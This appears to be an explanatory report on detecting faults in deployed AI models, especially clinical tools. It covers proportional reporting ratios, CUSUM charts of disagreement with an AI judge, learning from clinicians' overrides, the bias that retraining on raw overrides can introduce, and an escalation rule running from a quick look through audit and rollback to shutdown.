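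When a reviewer accepts a model's outputs without complaint, that is poor evidence that the model works if the reviewer has stopped checking them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, since one who no longer does so has probably stopped reviewing.

### Reporting ratios from drug safety

Drug regulators also have to find real problems in voluntary reports. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a symptom appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about others. A deployer can use it to compare complaints about a new version of a model with complaints about the old one.

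| | Mention forgetfulness | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| Old version | 60 | 4,000 | 1.5% |

The ratio is 7.5% divided by 1.5%, or 5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists common criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from the counts expected by chance. Here it is about 65, and the confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.7, so the complaints about forgetfulness meet all four criteria.

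The ratio is useful because the deployer doesn't need to know how many people had a problem and didn't report it. If only one in a hundred affected users complains, and that rate is the same for every problem and both versions, the missing reports cancel out. A new feedback button that doubled every kind of complaint would also leave the ratio unchanged.

But the ratio can be high even if forgetfulness has not become more common. Suppose the old version received 1,000 complaints a month, most of them about crashes and 15 about forgetfulness. The new version fixes the crashes and receives 200 complaints a month, still with 15 about forgetfulness. The share about forgetfulness has risen from 1.5% to 7.5%, which gives a ratio of 5. Conversely, if a new version is ten times worse in every respect, all complaints may rise in proportion, leaving every ratio at 1.

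For these reasons, *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that such ratios can't measure the true risk or establish a cause. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that several people may report the same event, and that news and social media coverage can change what people report. A popular post about a forgetful chatbot could produce a high ratio by itself. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of published signals from this kind of analysis, so it is unclear how many were real.

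Deployers have an advantage over drug regulators because their logs usually show how much each version was used. If the new version received 30 complaints about forgetfulness in 100,000 sessions and the old one received 60 in a million, the complaint rate rose from 6 to 30 per 100,000 sessions. Complaints about crashes don't affect this comparison. It still misses people who noticed a problem but didn't report it, and publicity can distort it.

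### Charting disagreement with an AI judge

When an AI judge grades a model's output, clinicians' disagreement with the judge can also be a signal. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians regularly audit a sample of cases and that hospitals track the disagreement rate on a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart. If an AI tool began omitting follow-up instructions from its notes and the judge kept passing the notes, the judge's scores would look normal while disagreement rose.

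An alarm wouldn't show whether the judge, the tool or the mix of patients had changed. The hospital could have the judge regrade a fixed set of old notes. Different verdicts would suggest that the judge had changed. If the verdicts were the same, the hospital would have to look at the tool and the recent cases.

Researchers have applied related statistical tests to old records of patient deaths at Bristol's children's heart surgery unit and under Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered many of his patients. But nobody has yet shown that charting disagreement with an AI judge finds faults sooner in a working hospital. Abou Mrad and colleagues say the feasibility and benefits of their proposals still need testing.

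### Learning from overrides

A more ambitious idea is to let the model learn from its users' overrides. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, treat an override as a preference: the clinician saw the model's recommendation and chose something else. They propose training clinical AI on these preferences in much the same way that companies train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. They sort overrides into five types:

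| Reason for the override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient isn't taking a prescribed drug, but the chart doesn't show it | The data the model receives |
| Medical judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | The recommendation |
| Workflow | The doctor has no time to discuss the drug today | Nothing in the model |
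| Local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's information about the clinic |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | Support for the clinician |

Overrides suggest a weakness in the model's information or recommendations when they come from missing information, medical judgement or a local protocol, but not when they come from workflow or a lack of skill. Clinicians rarely say why they overrode the model, so the software has to infer the reason from their past behaviour, their colleagues' decisions and what they did instead.

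Singh and colleagues give the example of a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. If 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they lack experience with the drug, a model that counts every override equally will stop recommending it. They call this suppression bias, and propose giving more weight to clinicians with more skill in that area. In a simplified version with invented weights, each of the 35 overrides counts for 0.3 and each of the 15 acceptances for 0.9, so the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 13.5 to 10.5.

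This weighting can discount clinicians who are right. The system estimates a clinician's skill partly from how well its own model predicts that clinician's decisions, so someone who often disagrees with the model for a good reason may look unskilled. To guard against this, the researchers would check the trained model against patients' outcomes, which again means waiting for those labels. They also warn that if the most skilled clinicians share a bad habit, giving them more weight will amplify it.

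Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, a healthcare company, and developed the idea while running a product there. They say validation is under way but report no results yet, so there is no evidence that the method improves recommendations or patients' health.

### The danger of retraining on biased overrides

Retraining on raw overrides can make a sound model worse. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, users overrode 600 wrong outputs and 1,800 right ones, and accepted 400 wrong ones. If the deployer treated every override as a correction, three-quarters of the corrections would be to outputs that were already right. The 400 wrong outputs that users accepted would also be treated as correct answers in retraining.

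Users' errors are often biased in one direction, and a model retrained on their decisions would learn the same bias. Allegheny call workers frequently compensated for scores that were too low but rarely for scores that were too high. Retraining on their decisions would probably have raised scores and caused more needless investigations of families. If doctors override a recommendation more often for one ethnic group without a medical reason, the model may learn to treat that group differently. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no safeguard against this yet.

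The mistake may then become invisible. Once a model stops recommending a drug, nobody can accept or override that recommendation, so the log contains nothing that would correct the mistake. The override rate may even fall, which looks like an improvement. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing recommendations that the model has stopped making and comparing its advice with medical guidelines.

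It is safer to use overrides to select cases for experts to label, and to have the experts also label a random sample of accepted outputs. The deployer can then retrain the model on the experts' labels and test the new version before release.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, describes a way to run that test with fewer expert labels. Both versions process the same cases, and experts label only a sample of those on which the versions disagree, because cases with identical answers don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on 2% of cases, the new one can be at most 2 percentage points less accurate, so a deployer who would tolerate a 3-point loss needs no labels.

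Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 audits on stored data. The method approved 56% of harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. It isn't designed for open-ended text, where two differently worded answers can be equally good. It also can't detect a fault that affects both versions equally, such as a broken data feed.

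### An escalation rule

An alarm is a reason to find out more, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. If faults begin about once a year, the override chart described above will average one real alarm and between one and two false ones a year, so only about 38% of its alarms will be real. The first response should therefore take little effort, and each more disruptive step should require stronger evidence or greater possible harm.

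| Response | When it is justified | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| A look | A CUSUM alarm, a reporting ratio that meets the usual criteria, or one complaint with a specific example | Somebody checks recent changes, output counts and the logged case, and calls the user |
| A labelled audit | The look finds no harmless explanation, or two independent sources point to the same problem | Experts label random samples of accepted and overridden outputs without knowing which is which |
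| A rollback | The problem began with an update, and a reproduced error or an audit points to that update | Engineers restore the previous version and check that the problem disappears |
| A shutdown | The fault could cause serious harm and no older version is safe | Staff switch to another way of working that they have already tested |

The cost of a mistake should determine how much evidence is enough. An audit is worthwhile if the probability of a fault, multiplied by the loss the audit would prevent, exceeds the cost of the audit. Suppose an audit costs £2,000. If finding a fault early would save £50,000, the audit is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 4%, so even the 6% from three people repeating one forum post would be enough. If it would save only £5,000, the probability must exceed 40%, so the 36% from three independent reports would fall just short.

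In a hospital, a model's failure can harm patients as well as lose money. Gaube and colleagues suggest judging a problem's severity by its scale, persistence and effect on patients. They recommend weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates.

A rollback can often go ahead on weaker evidence than a shutdown because it is easy to reverse and users keep a working tool. Anthropic withdrew a line from Claude Code's instructions as soon as one evaluation showed a 3% drop. But a rollback won't fix a fault outside the model. If a data feed is sending zeros, the old version will receive them too.

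Shutting a model down can also do harm because it stops any correct warnings, as the University of Michigan's pause in sepsis alerts did. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that an AI judge may be a safeguard, for example if it blocks unsafe answers or sends urgent cases to a doctor. They recommend checking before release that the fallback works, so that staff don't have to improvise one during an emergency.

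One credible report of serious harm should go straight to someone with the authority to stop the model, without waiting for statistical evidence. Statistical methods need repeated events, and each event here is an injured patient. Suppose a fault raises the rate of serious harm from 1 to 5 in every 10,000 outputs. At 200 outputs a day, a patient is harmed every ten days on average, so a chart that needs three cases would take about a month to raise an alarm.

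A report is credible if it identifies the output and the patient, and describes how the model could have contributed to the harm. The reporter's past record shouldn't matter, since a new nurse may be the only person who saw what happened. A senior clinician and an engineer should examine the case within hours and decide whether to restrict the model while they investigate. They should switch the model off before establishing the cause if staff can work safely without it and they can't rule out a risk to the next patient.
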